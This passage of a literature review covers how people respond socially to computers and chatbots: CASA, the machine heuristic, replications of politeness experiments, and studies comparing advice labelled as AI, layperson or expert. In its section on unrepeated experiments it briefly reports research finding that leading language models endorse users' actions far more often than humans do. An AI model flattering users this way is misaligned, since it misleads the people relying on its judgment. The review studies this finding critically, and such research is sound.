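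The two groups' maps were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.94 for the feeling of communicating and 0.90 for trustworthiness. Xu and colleagues conclude that the second group, which received no prompt, must have taken the cues into account mindlessly. The similarity shows that the prompt changed very little, but it does not show that the unprompted group answered without thinking. People can think of a smart speaker's voice without a researcher's prompt, and comparing a television with a book on a questionnaire takes reflection.

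### Whom the user takes to be speaking

People evidently do not need to have a real person in mind, such as the programmer, to respond socially to a computer. Sundar and Nass tested this by giving two groups an identical session at a computer. They told one group that it was dealing with the computer and the other that it was dealing with the people who wrote the software. If users think of the programmer anyway, both groups should respond alike, but they responded differently. A second study, which replaced the programmer with a person in another room, had a similar result.

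Early research on social responses to computers was done before most software moved to remote servers. Hong and Sundar (2011), in *Social Responses to Computers in Cloud Computing Environment*, found that people who used cloud services shifted their attention from the machine in front of them to the companies that provided the service. They warned that if people no longer respond socially to computers in the cloud, researchers will have to rethink the idea of a mindless social response altogether.

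Today's popular chatbots mostly run in the cloud too, and users may attribute their answers to different sources. When a chatbot tells the woman with the mole to see a doctor, she may take the advice as coming from the chatbot itself. If she attributes it to the company, she may suspect that the warning is there for legal protection and discount it. Or she may attribute it to the many people whose writing was used to train the model, which makes the answer closer to a summary of what people online say about moles. Only the first interpretation makes the chatbot a social actor in Nass's sense, but the second could still lower her trust and the third could raise it.

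A name and a persistent identity probably push users towards the first reading. Leonardo Borges built an agent called Liv on a commercial language model, gave it a phone number and an avatar, and added it to group chats with friends. A woman in one of the groups posted a photograph of her baby, was hurt when Liv did not react, and complained to Liv rather than to Borges, who could have explained its silence. The case shows that such reactions can happen but not how common they are, because Borges and Gill studied only one agent, among its builder's own friends. They also note that the same model can feel like a tool in one interface and like somebody in another.

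### The machine heuristic

In S. Shyam Sundar's later idea, the machine heuristic, the cue is instead a sign that a machine is at work, such as a label or an instant reply. A user who notices the sign thinks of a stereotype of machines and judges the message by that stereotype instead of examining it. Lew and Walther quote a passage in which Sundar describes the stereotype as partly positive (precise, objective, infallible) and partly negative (cold, unyielding and "prone to being hacked").

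The heuristic predicts that people will trust a chatbot on factual matters and distrust it on matters of feeling. If so, the woman with the mole would hesitate to ask it how to break the news to an anxious mother. The National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI* links the heuristic to a national Pew Research survey in which people favoured machines for some tasks. That result fits the heuristic, but it could also mean that people had simply noticed what machines do well.

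Much of the advice that people want from experts is both factual and personal. For example, whether an 80-year-old man should have a hip operation depends on the rate of complications and on how much he minds the pain. The heuristic gives no clear prediction for such advice. It is also unclear how much the stereotype persists among people who use chatbots, since a user who has caught one inventing a reference has good reason to stop thinking of machines as precise.

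Lee saw a deeper conflict between the machine heuristic and CASA, and proposed a way to resolve it in an article in *Human Communication Research* (2024). Lee and Lin (2025) explain the reasoning in *Minding the source*, an interview that shares the article's title. People rely on rules of thumb most when they are not thinking hard. If the machine heuristic is one of these rules, mindless users should treat machines and people very differently, but CASA predicts that they will treat the two alike. Lee proposes that users normally pay no attention to the source, and that they apply the machine heuristic when something fails to match their expectations and makes them notice the source.

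This would explain why a user can chat comfortably with a chatbot and then, after one bizarre reply, start treating it as a machine. But the stereotype includes accuracy, and a bizarre reply seems unlikely to make someone think the chatbot is accurate. Which half of the stereotype comes to mind probably depends on what caused the surprise. An uncannily exact answer might increase trust, while one that misses an obvious joke might reduce it. Lee told Lin that the model still needs testing and that she is prepared for parts of it to fail.

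Lew and Walther's experiment is relevant to both ideas, although they designed it before Lee published her model. People evaluated a conversation with an online shop's representative, whom the researchers described as either a human or a chatbot. The replies varied in speed and in how closely they followed from what the customer had said. Fast and relevant replies made the representative more credible, whether people thought it was human or not. But people consistently found the chatbot less socially attractive.

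Credibility here included competence, so a machine can apparently match a person as a source of information while remaining worse company. That distinction is useful for thinking about expertise, since people usually choose experts for their competence. But a shop assistant is not much of an expert, so matching one is weak evidence that a machine could match an expert. The experiment gave less support to the idea that surprise drives people's judgments, which is a problem for Lee's model.

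### Revisions of CASA

Gambino and colleagues also hold that people respond to machines mindlessly, but propose that they now follow a different script. In 1997, fewer than 40 percent of American households had a computer, and by 2016 more than 80 percent did. People new to computers had to rely on habits they had learned with other people. After years of using phones and voice assistants, they may have habits specific to machines, such as repeating a question in simpler words without apologising. Such habits could carry over from one kind of advice to another. Someone who has learned from a hundred good recipes to accept a chatbot's first answer may also accept its first answer about a drug dose.

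Lew and Walther object that Gambino and colleagues never explain how to test for a machine script or tell it from a human one. This omission is serious because it lets the theory fit any result. Researchers can attribute behavior to a human script when people treat a chatbot like a person, and to a machine script when they don't. To make the theory testable, researchers would have to describe a particular machine script in advance and show that people who have used chatbots more follow it more closely.

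Lombard and Xu renamed the paradigm Media Are Social Actors and ranked the cues. They call a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape primary cues, each of which can produce a social response on its own. Size, movement, a mechanical voice and language are secondary cues, which may not be enough on their own. Lombard and Xu expect mindless responses mainly to machines with many strong cues, such as lifelike robots. When the cues are weak, as with a car its owner has named, a social response is more likely to be deliberate.

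Reeves and Nass found that a voice made people no more polite than text did, which counts against the prediction that people will respond more socially to a chatbot that speaks than to one that writes. Lombard and Xu's reasons for ranking language low fit language models poorly. One of their examples is a water bottle labelled "drink me", which cannot reply. They accept elsewhere that responsiveness is enough to produce a social response, and a chatbot is responsive, so their scheme places it in two categories at once.

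They also wanted a theory that evidence could refute, but they only partly succeeded. Their first proposition is that every media technology has at least some potential to evoke a social response, and they extend the argument even to a hammer. If a study finds that people do not treat machines as humans, they reply that people also treat children, strangers and friends differently from one another. That is true, but it makes it hard to imagine a response that would not count as social.

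Kaptelinin and Dalli (2025) go further and drop the idea that people respond to machines automatically. They argue that the situation in which someone uses an object makes it a social actor or a tool. A man might use the same chatbot as a calculator for his tax return and as a confidant when he writes to it about his divorce. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) likewise treats a language model as something users keep redefining as they use it, and notes that researchers do not yet know how and why users switch between different ways of seeing it.

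Kefi and colleagues, cited in *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026), place such technology in a "transitional zone" between tool and human. Yu and colleagues' study suggests that people can move within this zone quickly. Twenty people kept a diary for a week while using Social.AI, a social network on which AI agents play the other members. Participants brought social expectations to the agents, but many of these gave way to fatigue as the replies came to seem shallow, repetitive and too flattering.

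How people use chatbots probably depends on context, but that idea predicts little without specifying which contexts produce which response. It suggests that a single measure of how people "see AI" will be misleading, because the same person may defer to a chatbot about a tax rule but argue with it about a marriage.

### From social actor to expert

If a user applies a human script to a chatbot, she still has to choose which one, because people have no script for dealing with a person in general. A diner may thank the waiter but send back the soup, friends may confide in each other but ignore each other's advice about money, and a patient may be curt with a surgeon but still agree to the operation. Courtesy, turn-taking and returned favours can be part of any of these relationships, so showing them towards a computer does not show that a person regards it as a specialist.

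Of the features that Nass and Moon listed, filling a human role bears most directly on whether people treat a machine's advice as an expert's. The Stanford experimenters often gave the computer a fixed role, such as tutor in a lesson they had arranged, but a general chatbot has no such role. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that users readily bring human social expectations to a model once designers present it as a speaker, assistant, companion or agent. But the words "assistant" and "companion" don't imply that the user should defer to the model, because an assistant takes orders and a companion offers sympathy. The Stanford researchers had to add another cue to make people credit a machine with special knowledge, such as a sign reading "News Television" or a male voice for a lesson on technology.

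Research on how people judge one another separates warmth from competence, and the distinction seems to apply to language models too. Bie, Wang and Long (2026), in *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction*, describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which people judged language models on both. Competence better predicted whether they intended to keep using a model, while warmth better predicted how much they liked it. A friendly manner may therefore make people like a chatbot without leading them to treat it as much of an authority. However, the study measured intentions to use a model, and people can keep using one without accepting its judgment over their own.

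Bie and colleagues also suggest that CASA may no longer fit very capable models. They write that some users no longer expect such a model to have human limitations and want only speed and precision, so these users find humility or tact a waste of time. Researchers may need a "superhuman expert paradigm" to account for this. The suggestion is only a hypothesis for now, because Bie and colleagues rely on what they call preliminary observations and give no data.

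The name may also be wrong for what they describe. They ask whether users treat such a system as a social actor or as an "ultra-powerful tool", and someone who wants precise output without the courtesies sounds much more like the user of a tool. People who rely on an expert accept a judgment they could not have reached or checked themselves. A better test would give users a recommendation that conflicts with their own view, word it bluntly for some and tactfully for others, and compare how often each group follows it. If the proposal is right, users of the most capable models should follow the blunt version at least as often as the tactful one. If users still want a social actor, they should follow the tactful version more often.

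*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* cites research in which people forgave a system's errors more readily when they thought of it as a social actor capable of missteps. The machine heuristic predicts that people will be less forgiving, so their reactions to a mistake would also help distinguish the two explanations. But people forgive waiters and friends as well as doctors, so a user who forgives a chatbot's mistake may not regard it as an expert.

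Treating a chatbot as a person could even reduce its influence. People usually accept a calculator's answer in full but discount other people's opinions. If a friendly voice leads a user to hear a chatbot's answer as one more person's opinion, she may follow it less closely than she would a plain readout.

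## Attempts to repeat the original findings

Repeating the Stanford experiments decades later can help show whether people's social responses to computers are evolved or habits. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands and describes the study as the first direct replication, meaning that it follows the original procedure as closely as possible. Researchers may not have tried this sooner because, if the responses are evolved as the theory holds, they would not change in a few decades.

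### The politeness experiment with 132 people

Heyselaar planned the sample to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5). After being tutored by a computer, 74 people used that same computer to rate it, and 58 used an identical one in the next room. The participants were mostly women, and their average age was about 23. Heyselaar left out the group that answered on paper, because people may answer differently there for reasons unrelated to politeness.

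| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 10 and 10 | 74 and 58 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Effect size (d) | about 1.6 | −0.03 |
| 95% interval for d | 0.6 to 2.6 | −0.4 to 0.3 |

Neither the average rating (p = 0.852) nor the spread of ratings (p = 0.533) differed reliably between the two machines.

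For two separate groups, the effect size d can be calculated from the reported test statistic t as t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The original t of 3.5, with 10 people in each group, gives a d of 3.5 × √0.2, or about 1.6. For the replication, √(1/74 + 1/58) is about 0.175, which is roughly the standard error of d when d is close to zero. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the replication's d of −0.03, from about −0.4 to 0.3.

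The replication therefore rules out an effect as large as the original one, at least for Dutch students using a desktop computer, but it does not rule out a small one. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take nearly 800 people.

The true effect may also have been smaller in the 1990s than the original figure suggests. With 10 people per group, a difference had to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.3 standard deviations, a significant result would have been at least three times too large. Politeness towards computers may therefore have declined less than the two results suggest. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the original finding, because the Stanford group reported the same pattern in two later studies of 30 people each.

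### Whether the effect belongs to new technology

Heyselaar suggests that people apply social rules to a technology only while it is new. People often rate unfamiliar technology highly at first and lose enthusiasm later, which is called the novelty effect. Heyselaar cites research in which children initially learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people who talked with a chatbot over three weeks found it less likable and less believable with each conversation.

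The original participants used computers every day, which seems to count against this explanation. Heyselaar replies that they mostly used them for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them, marked their answers and praised itself would still have been a novelty. If this is right, people will stop treating chatbots and robots as social actors too. Heyselaar thinks that applications such as robot tutors and virtual therapists might then stop being viable within a generation.

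The experiment cannot establish this, because every participant used the same familiar kind of machine. A test of novelty would have to compare new technology with familiar technology, or new users with experienced ones. Much else had changed since the 1990s. Hong and Sundar found that cloud services drew users' attention away from the machine in front of them. If other online services have done the same, users' social responses may have shifted to chatbots, and those responses need not fade as chatbots become familiar.

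Earlier studies do not fit the novelty explanation neatly either. Heyselaar contrasts successful tests on new technology, such as a robot that asked for help in 2016, with unsuccessful ones on technology that was no longer new, such as robots in 2021. But robots are unlikely to have stopped being new to most people in those five years. Heyselaar's list of successes also includes a 2018 study by Carolus and colleagues of politeness towards smartphones, which most people were used to by then. Conversely, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, found that people were not polite to small computers, even though these were newer than desktop ones.

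Experiments with more humanlike machines have also had mixed results. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character, and then evaluated him. Some answered questions from Max, while others filled in a paper questionnaire, either facing Max or in another room. There was a politeness effect, but differences between speaking to Max and writing on paper may have contributed to it. The open-science organisation FORRT keeps an atlas of replications, which lists only one attempt to repeat *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999). Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) made that attempt with a robot, and their data did not support the hypotheses. The atlas omits Heyselaar's study, which followed the 1999 paper's procedure.

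Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines. People now expect computers to share information, so those who moved to the next room may have assumed that the first computer would receive their ratings. The averages are consistent with this. Both groups gave 5.7, close to the 5.6 that people in the original experiment gave when they rated the computer on that same computer, and well above the 4.5 they gave elsewhere. The spread of ratings was also closer to that of the original polite group. This is only suggestive, because Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the session more than Stanford students did, or used the rating scale differently. A follow-up could test the idea by telling some participants that neither computer is connected to anything.

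The replication also tested only one social rule. People who are no longer polite to computers might still return their favours or believe their flattery. Heyselaar calls for direct replications of the other experiments.

### Leaving a choice for a robot

In *One size fits all?* (2026), Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, including Heyselaar, tested whether people show robots a small everyday kindness. If you choose first from two blue pens and one black one, taking the black pen leaves the next person with only blue, while taking a blue one leaves them a choice. Psychologists call this consideration social mindfulness and measure it by how often people take one of the matching items.

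In the first study, 32 people kept a small robot called Cozmo at home for three days and spent at least 20 minutes a day with it. Cozmo can recognise faces, play games and display emotions. Participants chose among sets of items twice, once imagining they were taking something home and once knowing Cozmo would choose next. They were no more considerate when Cozmo was going to choose, on either the first day or the third.

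Participants rated Cozmo as more humanlike on the third day than on the first, so the impression of humanness grew with familiarity. If a simple version of the novelty explanation were right, it would have faded. This change did not lead participants to treat the robot more considerately. However, a study of 32 people can easily miss a modest change in behaviour, and three days is a short time to get to know a robot.

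The participants may also have reasoned that a robot has no use for a pen. Nientimp and colleagues checked this by having 180 students rate how useful various objects would be to humans and to robots. The items from the usual test averaged 5.8 out of 10 for humans and 1.3 for robots. For the second study, the researchers switched to objects such as USB sticks, routers and cable pliers, which the students had rated about equally useful to both.

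Another 200 students then made some choices with a human choosing next and others with a robot choosing next. This time they appeared considerate towards both, with no reliable difference. A description of the human's feelings and intentions increased considerate choices, but a similar description of the robot had almost no effect.

Nientimp and colleagues interpret their work as support for critics of CASA, but in the second study the robot received about as much consideration as the human, which does not fit that interpretation well. The second study is not good evidence for CASA either. No participants in it chose without a partner, so the choices may have had nothing to do with consideration. Two of the three objects match, so someone who picks at random because they do not care which cable they get will look considerate two times out of three.

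The first study shows that researchers who borrow a test from human psychology can wrongly conclude that people aren't responding socially to a robot, when those people are making a sensible judgment about what robots need. Advice experiments carry a similar risk, since someone may reject a chatbot's restaurant recommendation simply because a chatbot cannot taste food.

### Courtesy towards chatbots

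Chatbots have improved so quickly that researchers have begun to repeat even recent experiments on them. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a study from Tilburg University, repeated a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on chatbots that represent brands. It tested the effect of a "conversational human voice", a writing style that sounds like a person talking rather than a company announcement. The style still made people feel more strongly that somebody was there, and this improved their attitude to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019.

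The novelty explanation predicts smaller effects, but replications on any topic often find smaller effects than the original studies did. A chatbot that sounded human would also have stood out more in 2019, when most chatbots didn't sound human. The style had no significant overall effect on how competent the chatbot seemed, which matters more for the question of expertise.

In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) measured how politely 1,684 people wrote to an AI during a series of text-based tasks. The AI had no icon, a robot icon or a human face. Politeness declined over the session, apart from a brief rise at the start of a second task, and declined more slowly when the AI had a humanlike picture. It also declined faster than in an existing set of conversations between people. According to Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, the experiment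 took place between May and July 2024 and used a single unnamed model, so people may behave differently with today's chatbots.

The brief rise suggests that people treat a new task a little like a new encounter and open it with courtesies, which fits CASA. The faster decline suggests that they soon drop those courtesies. However, the comparison with human conversations is weak because Lazebnik and colleagues did not randomly assign people to human and AI partners, so the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways, such as how much there was to get done.

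A decline within one session is also different from a decline over years of use. If courtesy depended on novelty, people who used AI every day should have been less polite than the rest. Lazebnik and colleagues found that daily use was associated with slightly more politeness after they adjusted for other differences, although daily users were less polite before the adjustment. Younger participants were less polite overall, so age may explain some of that unadjusted difference.

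People sometimes say "please" to an AI deliberately rather than mindlessly. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle describes courtesy to AI as a sign of respect for oneself rather than for the machine. Someone who is polite for that reason has thought about it and knows they are addressing a machine.

Unlike the Stanford group, Hu and colleagues found that voice affected politeness. Mehta and colleagues report that people in the experiment were more polite to ChatGPT when speaking than when typing, and also considered it more conscious. The experiment had only 25 participants, all students at one university, so the result is not conclusive.

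Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, looked for a subtler sign of social behaviour in everyday use. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and tone, so Mitiaeva and Xiao scored how closely each message resembled the one before it in 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. In the ChatGPT conversations, the resemblance declined over time. Softening language, such as hedges and apologies, was followed by greater resemblance in conversations between people, but by less when ChatGPT used it.

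Users therefore do not seem to respond to ChatGPT's tact as they would to another person's. But the two sets of conversations are very different. People in the human set chatted as equals about topics they had been given material to read on, whereas ChatGPT's users made requests and received much longer replies. Mitiaeva and Xiao reduced this problem by comparing the two speakers within each set, but the patterns are still correlations. ChatGPT may use more softening language when it refuses a request or corrects a mistake, and the user's next message would then differ because of the refusal or correction, not the softening.

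### Expecting a chatbot to notice sarcasm

People often overestimate how well others understand them. Listeners who know why a speaker is being sarcastic tend to assume that everyone else will notice the sarcasm too. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) tested whether people make the same mistake about chatbots.

They showed 327 German-speaking students recordings of ChatGPT's voice function in scenarios about student life. In one scenario, a student called Hannah asks a chatbot whether the cafeteria is open, and it tells her that she has another 30 minutes. She gets her lunch there in one version and finds the doors locked in the other. Either way, she then tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The remark has the same neutral tone in both versions, and the chatbot has no way of knowing what she found.

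When events had gone badly for the student, participants said in 35.8 percent of cases that the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic, compared with 1.4 percent when events had gone well. The effect was large (d = 1.14, calculated from the differences in each person's answers). Participants less often expected the chatbot to act on this understanding. Given a choice of two replies, they expected an apology or similar response in 17.7 percent of cases when events had gone badly and 3.75 percent when they had gone well.

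Petrasch and Jucks expected CASA to apply because chatbots are still new. But about two thirds of their participants had extensive experience with chatbots, and the result did not vary with experience or frequency of use. This is some evidence against the novelty explanation, although the study included few people who had hardly ever used a chatbot.

It is less clear that the mistake is a social response. Petrasch and Jucks argue that people would not make it about an ordinary object, but they did not test this, and they had no comparison group that judged a human listener. People can also forget that a plain tool lacks information they have. Someone who types "jaguar" into a search engine while thinking of the car may be surprised to see pictures of cats, without regarding the search engine as a person.

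Whatever its cause, the mistake could affect the advice people receive. The woman with the mole may fail to mention that her father had skin cancer because it is so prominent in her own mind. A doctor would probably ask about it, but a chatbot may answer without asking.

### Experiments that nobody seems to have repeated

No one appears to have published a repetition of the politeness or flattery experiments with a language model. The closest work on flattery is by Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also studied the effects of such agreement in three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. Fogg and Nass studied a different question, because their participants knew that the praise was unrelated to their performance. Someone who welcomes a chatbot's approval may simply believe that the chatbot has considered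 the matter and agrees.

To repeat the politeness experiment, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a different computer. A new conversation with the same chatbot may not be different enough, especially if the chatbot remembers its users. A rival company's chatbot would be more clearly different. Participants could take a scripted lesson from one chatbot, then rate it either in the same conversation or in one with the rival chatbot. The study could test the novelty explanation directly, which the 2022 experiment could not do, by including both newcomers and people with years of experience.

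## Experiments that label the same advice as human, expert or AI

Several experiments on AI advice work like the imagined test with the mole. Participants all read the same advice but see different labels for its source, so any reliable difference in their ratings comes from what they think of that source.

A blind comparison instead varies the text and hides its source. Researchers ask people to judge one answer from a person and another from an AI without telling them which is which. This measures how good the texts seem, not how much standing their authors have. People might rate a student's unsigned essay above a professor's, but that would not lead them to defer to the student.

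Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) combined the two designs in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*. They used answers to patients' questions from a chatbot and from physicians, and crossed the actual source of each answer with the source readers believed it came from. This separates readers' liking for the chatbot's writing from their reaction to thinking a chatbot wrote it.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, point out that keeping the words identical removes the tone and reasoning by which people normally recognise a source. The shared text often comes from an AI, so it may sound odd when labelled as a doctor's. If readers doubt the label, the experiment will underestimate the label's effect.

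A label experiment also benefits from a group that sees no label. If people rate the same advice higher when it is labelled as a doctor's than as a chatbot's, the doctor label may have raised the rating or the chatbot label may have lowered it. Researchers cannot tell which happened without ratings of the unlabelled advice.

### When readers do not know the author

AI advice has done well in blind comparisons. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style, then had it answer the same dilemmas.

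In a pilot study, 187 people judged the advice, including business students and a panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. They found the two sources about equally useful when they rated one answer at a time, but chose the AI's answer 57 percent of the time when they had to pick between the two. The ethics panel chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of its members made this choice, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

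People who receive advice may judge it differently from professionals who give it. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) took questions from ung.no, a Norwegian government service where professionals answer young people, and paired each professional's answer with one from ChatGPT. The 123 pupils who judged the answers found ChatGPT's more relevant and useful, but the 31 professionals who judged them, all from ung.no, had no strong preference.

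These results depend on which human answers the researchers choose. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where physicians reply to questions from the public. Some are roughly written. One, about taping fingers to prevent injuries, begins "Tape is usually: Applied one of two ways". Without knowing who wrote the answers, 96 people rated accurate ones from GPT-3, an early language model, as more trustworthy than the doctors' (4.26 against 3.85 out of 5).

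Participants also did not reliably notice when the AI was wrong. Four physicians had checked 150 of GPT-3's answers and classed 44 percent as low in accuracy. Participants rated a selection of these low-accuracy answers at 4.06 for trustworthiness, not reliably different from their rating of the doctors' answers. Laypeople's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether medical advice is right.

Legal advice is also hard for a layperson to judge. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, had lawyers and ChatGPT answer 18 questions about UK law. One question came from a homeowner whose council had insisted on a plain timber fence. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that limits on colour and material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. Both answers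 cite legislation in a confident tone, and few readers could tell which advice was better.

Across all 18 questions, people who were not told who wrote the advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on the lawyers' (d = 0.55, calculated from the differences in each person's ratings). A second experiment with 78 people had the same result, with a smaller effect (d = 0.37). The lawyers were unpaid and had been told to be brief, so a paying client might have received better answers. In a third experiment, 110 people told ChatGPT's answers from the lawyers' more often than expected by chance, so people who were not told the source may sometimes have guessed it.

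### AI against a layperson

In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) first asked 283 people whether they would rather get advice from a human or an AI on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). People leaned most strongly towards humans for relationships (81), less strongly for legal questions (66), health (65) and finance (63), and slightly towards AI for technology (46). The question did not specify what kind of human, so people may have been thinking of a lawyer for legal questions and a friend for relationships.

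Osborne and Bailey then focused on dating, where they expected the most resistance to AI. They asked ChatGPT and 95 online workers to advise a friend who found it hard to be authentic on dates. In a blind comparison, 168 people rated ChatGPT's answer as more effective than a randomly chosen worker's (5.89 against 5.23 out of 7), and also rated it higher for quality and authenticity.

In the label experiment, 527 people read ChatGPT's answer. Some knew that ChatGPT had written it, while the others believed that another online worker had.

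| Rating out of 7 | Labelled as ChatGPT's | Labelled as an online worker's | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 5.30 | 5.85 | 0.45 |
| Quality | 5.41 | 5.74 | 0.30 |
| Authenticity | 5.02 | 5.78 | 0.59 |
| Would recommend it | 5.32 | 5.72 | 0.33 |

The gap in authenticity is the easiest to explain, because ChatGPT has never dated anyone and cannot speak from experience. But readers also thought the same words would be less effective coming from ChatGPT. For this kind of advice, they rated the AI below a stranger with no known qualifications, so they were not treating it as an expert.

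Osborne and Bailey also had people write their own advice and compare it with ChatGPT's. When 364 people knew ChatGPT had written the other answer, they rated it about as effective as their own (5.62 against 5.65). In a separate study, 380 people who believed the other answer came from another online worker rated it above their own for effectiveness (5.84 against 5.55) and quality (6.01 against 5.34). People were evidently less willing to admit that another answer was better than theirs when they knew ChatGPT had written it.

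Logg and colleagues found the reverse with numerical estimates, where people relied more on an algorithm than on other participants. The machine heuristic would explain both results, since guessing a person's weight is closer to measurement than advising a friend about dating is. But the studies also measured different things. Logg and colleagues measured how far people changed their answers, while Osborne and Bailey asked for opinions of a text.

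A layperson who is close to the user has a further advantage. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes four studies by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky in which people in relationships imagined investing money. In the first, they imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a safer fund and a riskier one. Either their partner or an automated financial advisor then recommended switching to the other fund. People were more likely to follow their partner, but the gap closed when the automated advisor had a human name.

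Participants' belief that the advisor cared about them predicted their choice better than their belief that it was competent. People may therefore prefer a human's advice without regarding the human as more expert. The study also compared AI with a partner, who is an unusual layperson because couples often share money and ignoring a partner's advice can cause an argument, so we can learn little from the study about how AI compares with laypeople in general.

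In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment on financial advice, labeling the advice as coming from an online forum or an AI did not reliably change how readers rated it compared with no label. The experiment gives no sign of the penalty found for ChatGPT's dating advice, though it does not prove that readers regard forums and AI equally.

### AI against an expert

The clearest evidence on experts comes from medicine. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked about a medical matter such as acid reflux or giving up smoking. The researchers attributed the same replies to a physician, an AI chatbot or a physician working with AI.

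In the first experiment, people rated the replies as less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathetic (d = 0.27) when they thought a chatbot had written them, but equally easy to understand. The second experiment replicated these results, and people were also less willing to follow the chatbot's advice (d of at least 0.31). People rated a physician who worked with AI no better than the chatbot alone.

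By contrast, Hermann and Alberhasky found that romantic partners' advice was just as persuasive when AI had helped them. The reason may be that people value a partner's advice because the partner cares about them, which using AI does not change. They value a physician's advice for the physician's own knowledge, and may doubt that knowledge if the physician uses AI.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) compared a human nurse with ChatGPT and an "AI nurse" that had supposedly received special medical training. The 1,502 participants rated advice from the human nurse as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than advice from ChatGPT (3.21) or the AI nurse (3.13). They still considered both AI sources fairly competent, rating them almost 5 out of 7 on average, against 5.6 for the human nurse.

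Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice was what people would expect, which makes their study a better test of deference than most. In one scenario, a patient with chest discomfort received either the expected advice to seek emergency care or the surprising advice to treat it as acid reflux. Both were medically sound, because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Someone who defers to an expert should accept the surprising advice almost as readily as the expected one.

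Across the chest discomfort scenario and another about diet, participants agreed less strongly that the patient should take surprising advice (3.12 out of 4) than expected advice (3.40). This gap was larger than the one between the nurse (3.36) and ChatGPT (3.22). Participants thought the nurse more credible, but the drop for surprising advice did not depend reliably on which of them gave it. Whether advice sounds right may therefore matter more than whether it comes from a nurse or an AI.

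People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but no such pattern appeared for ChatGPT. The correlation is weak and the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that some people may turn to a medical AI because they distrust doctors. It would be odd to describe those people as treating the AI like a doctor.

Shekar and colleagues found smaller label effects when they gave 100 people the same mixture of answers from doctors and GPT-3. They told each person, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference overall, but people trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not have this effect on GPT-3's inaccurate answers. The study was small and allowed many comparisons, so this pattern is weak evidence until it is replicated.

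Physicians may react to the label too. In the same project, six physicians who did not know who had written each answer rated the doctors' and GPT-3's answers about equally, while three who did know rated GPT-3's lower. But these were different physicians, and with so few in the second group, they could simply have had stricter standards for the AI's answers.

A study of psychological advice seems to show a much stronger preference for experts. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed Swedish clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists, to judge replies to letters in a newspaper's advice column. Each letter had one reply from the paper's expert and one from a GPT-4 chatbot. The clinicians guessed the authors correctly 45 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, and rated the chatbot's replies somewhat higher for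 emotional empathy. Yet 93.55 percent preferred whichever reply they believed an expert had written. (No whole number of people out of 43 gives 93.55 percent, so the figure is probably a share of their judgments.)

Nobody had told the clinicians who wrote each reply, so their preference doesn't show that they deferred to expertise. They may have decided that an expert wrote a reply because they found it wise. They evidently associated good advice with experts and poor advice with AI, which is evidence of AI's reputation in the profession. To measure the effect of the label itself, the researchers would have had to assign it at random.

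In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of assessments related to the 2024 Olympic Games, people were slightly more confident in their own assessments after receiving information labelled as AI than information labelled as an expert's. The difference was only about 0.1 on the rating scale, and confidence in one's own answer is not quite the same as respect for the source. Still, the result suggests that the expert's advantage in medicine may not extend to every subject.

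### A premium for the expert or a penalty for the AI

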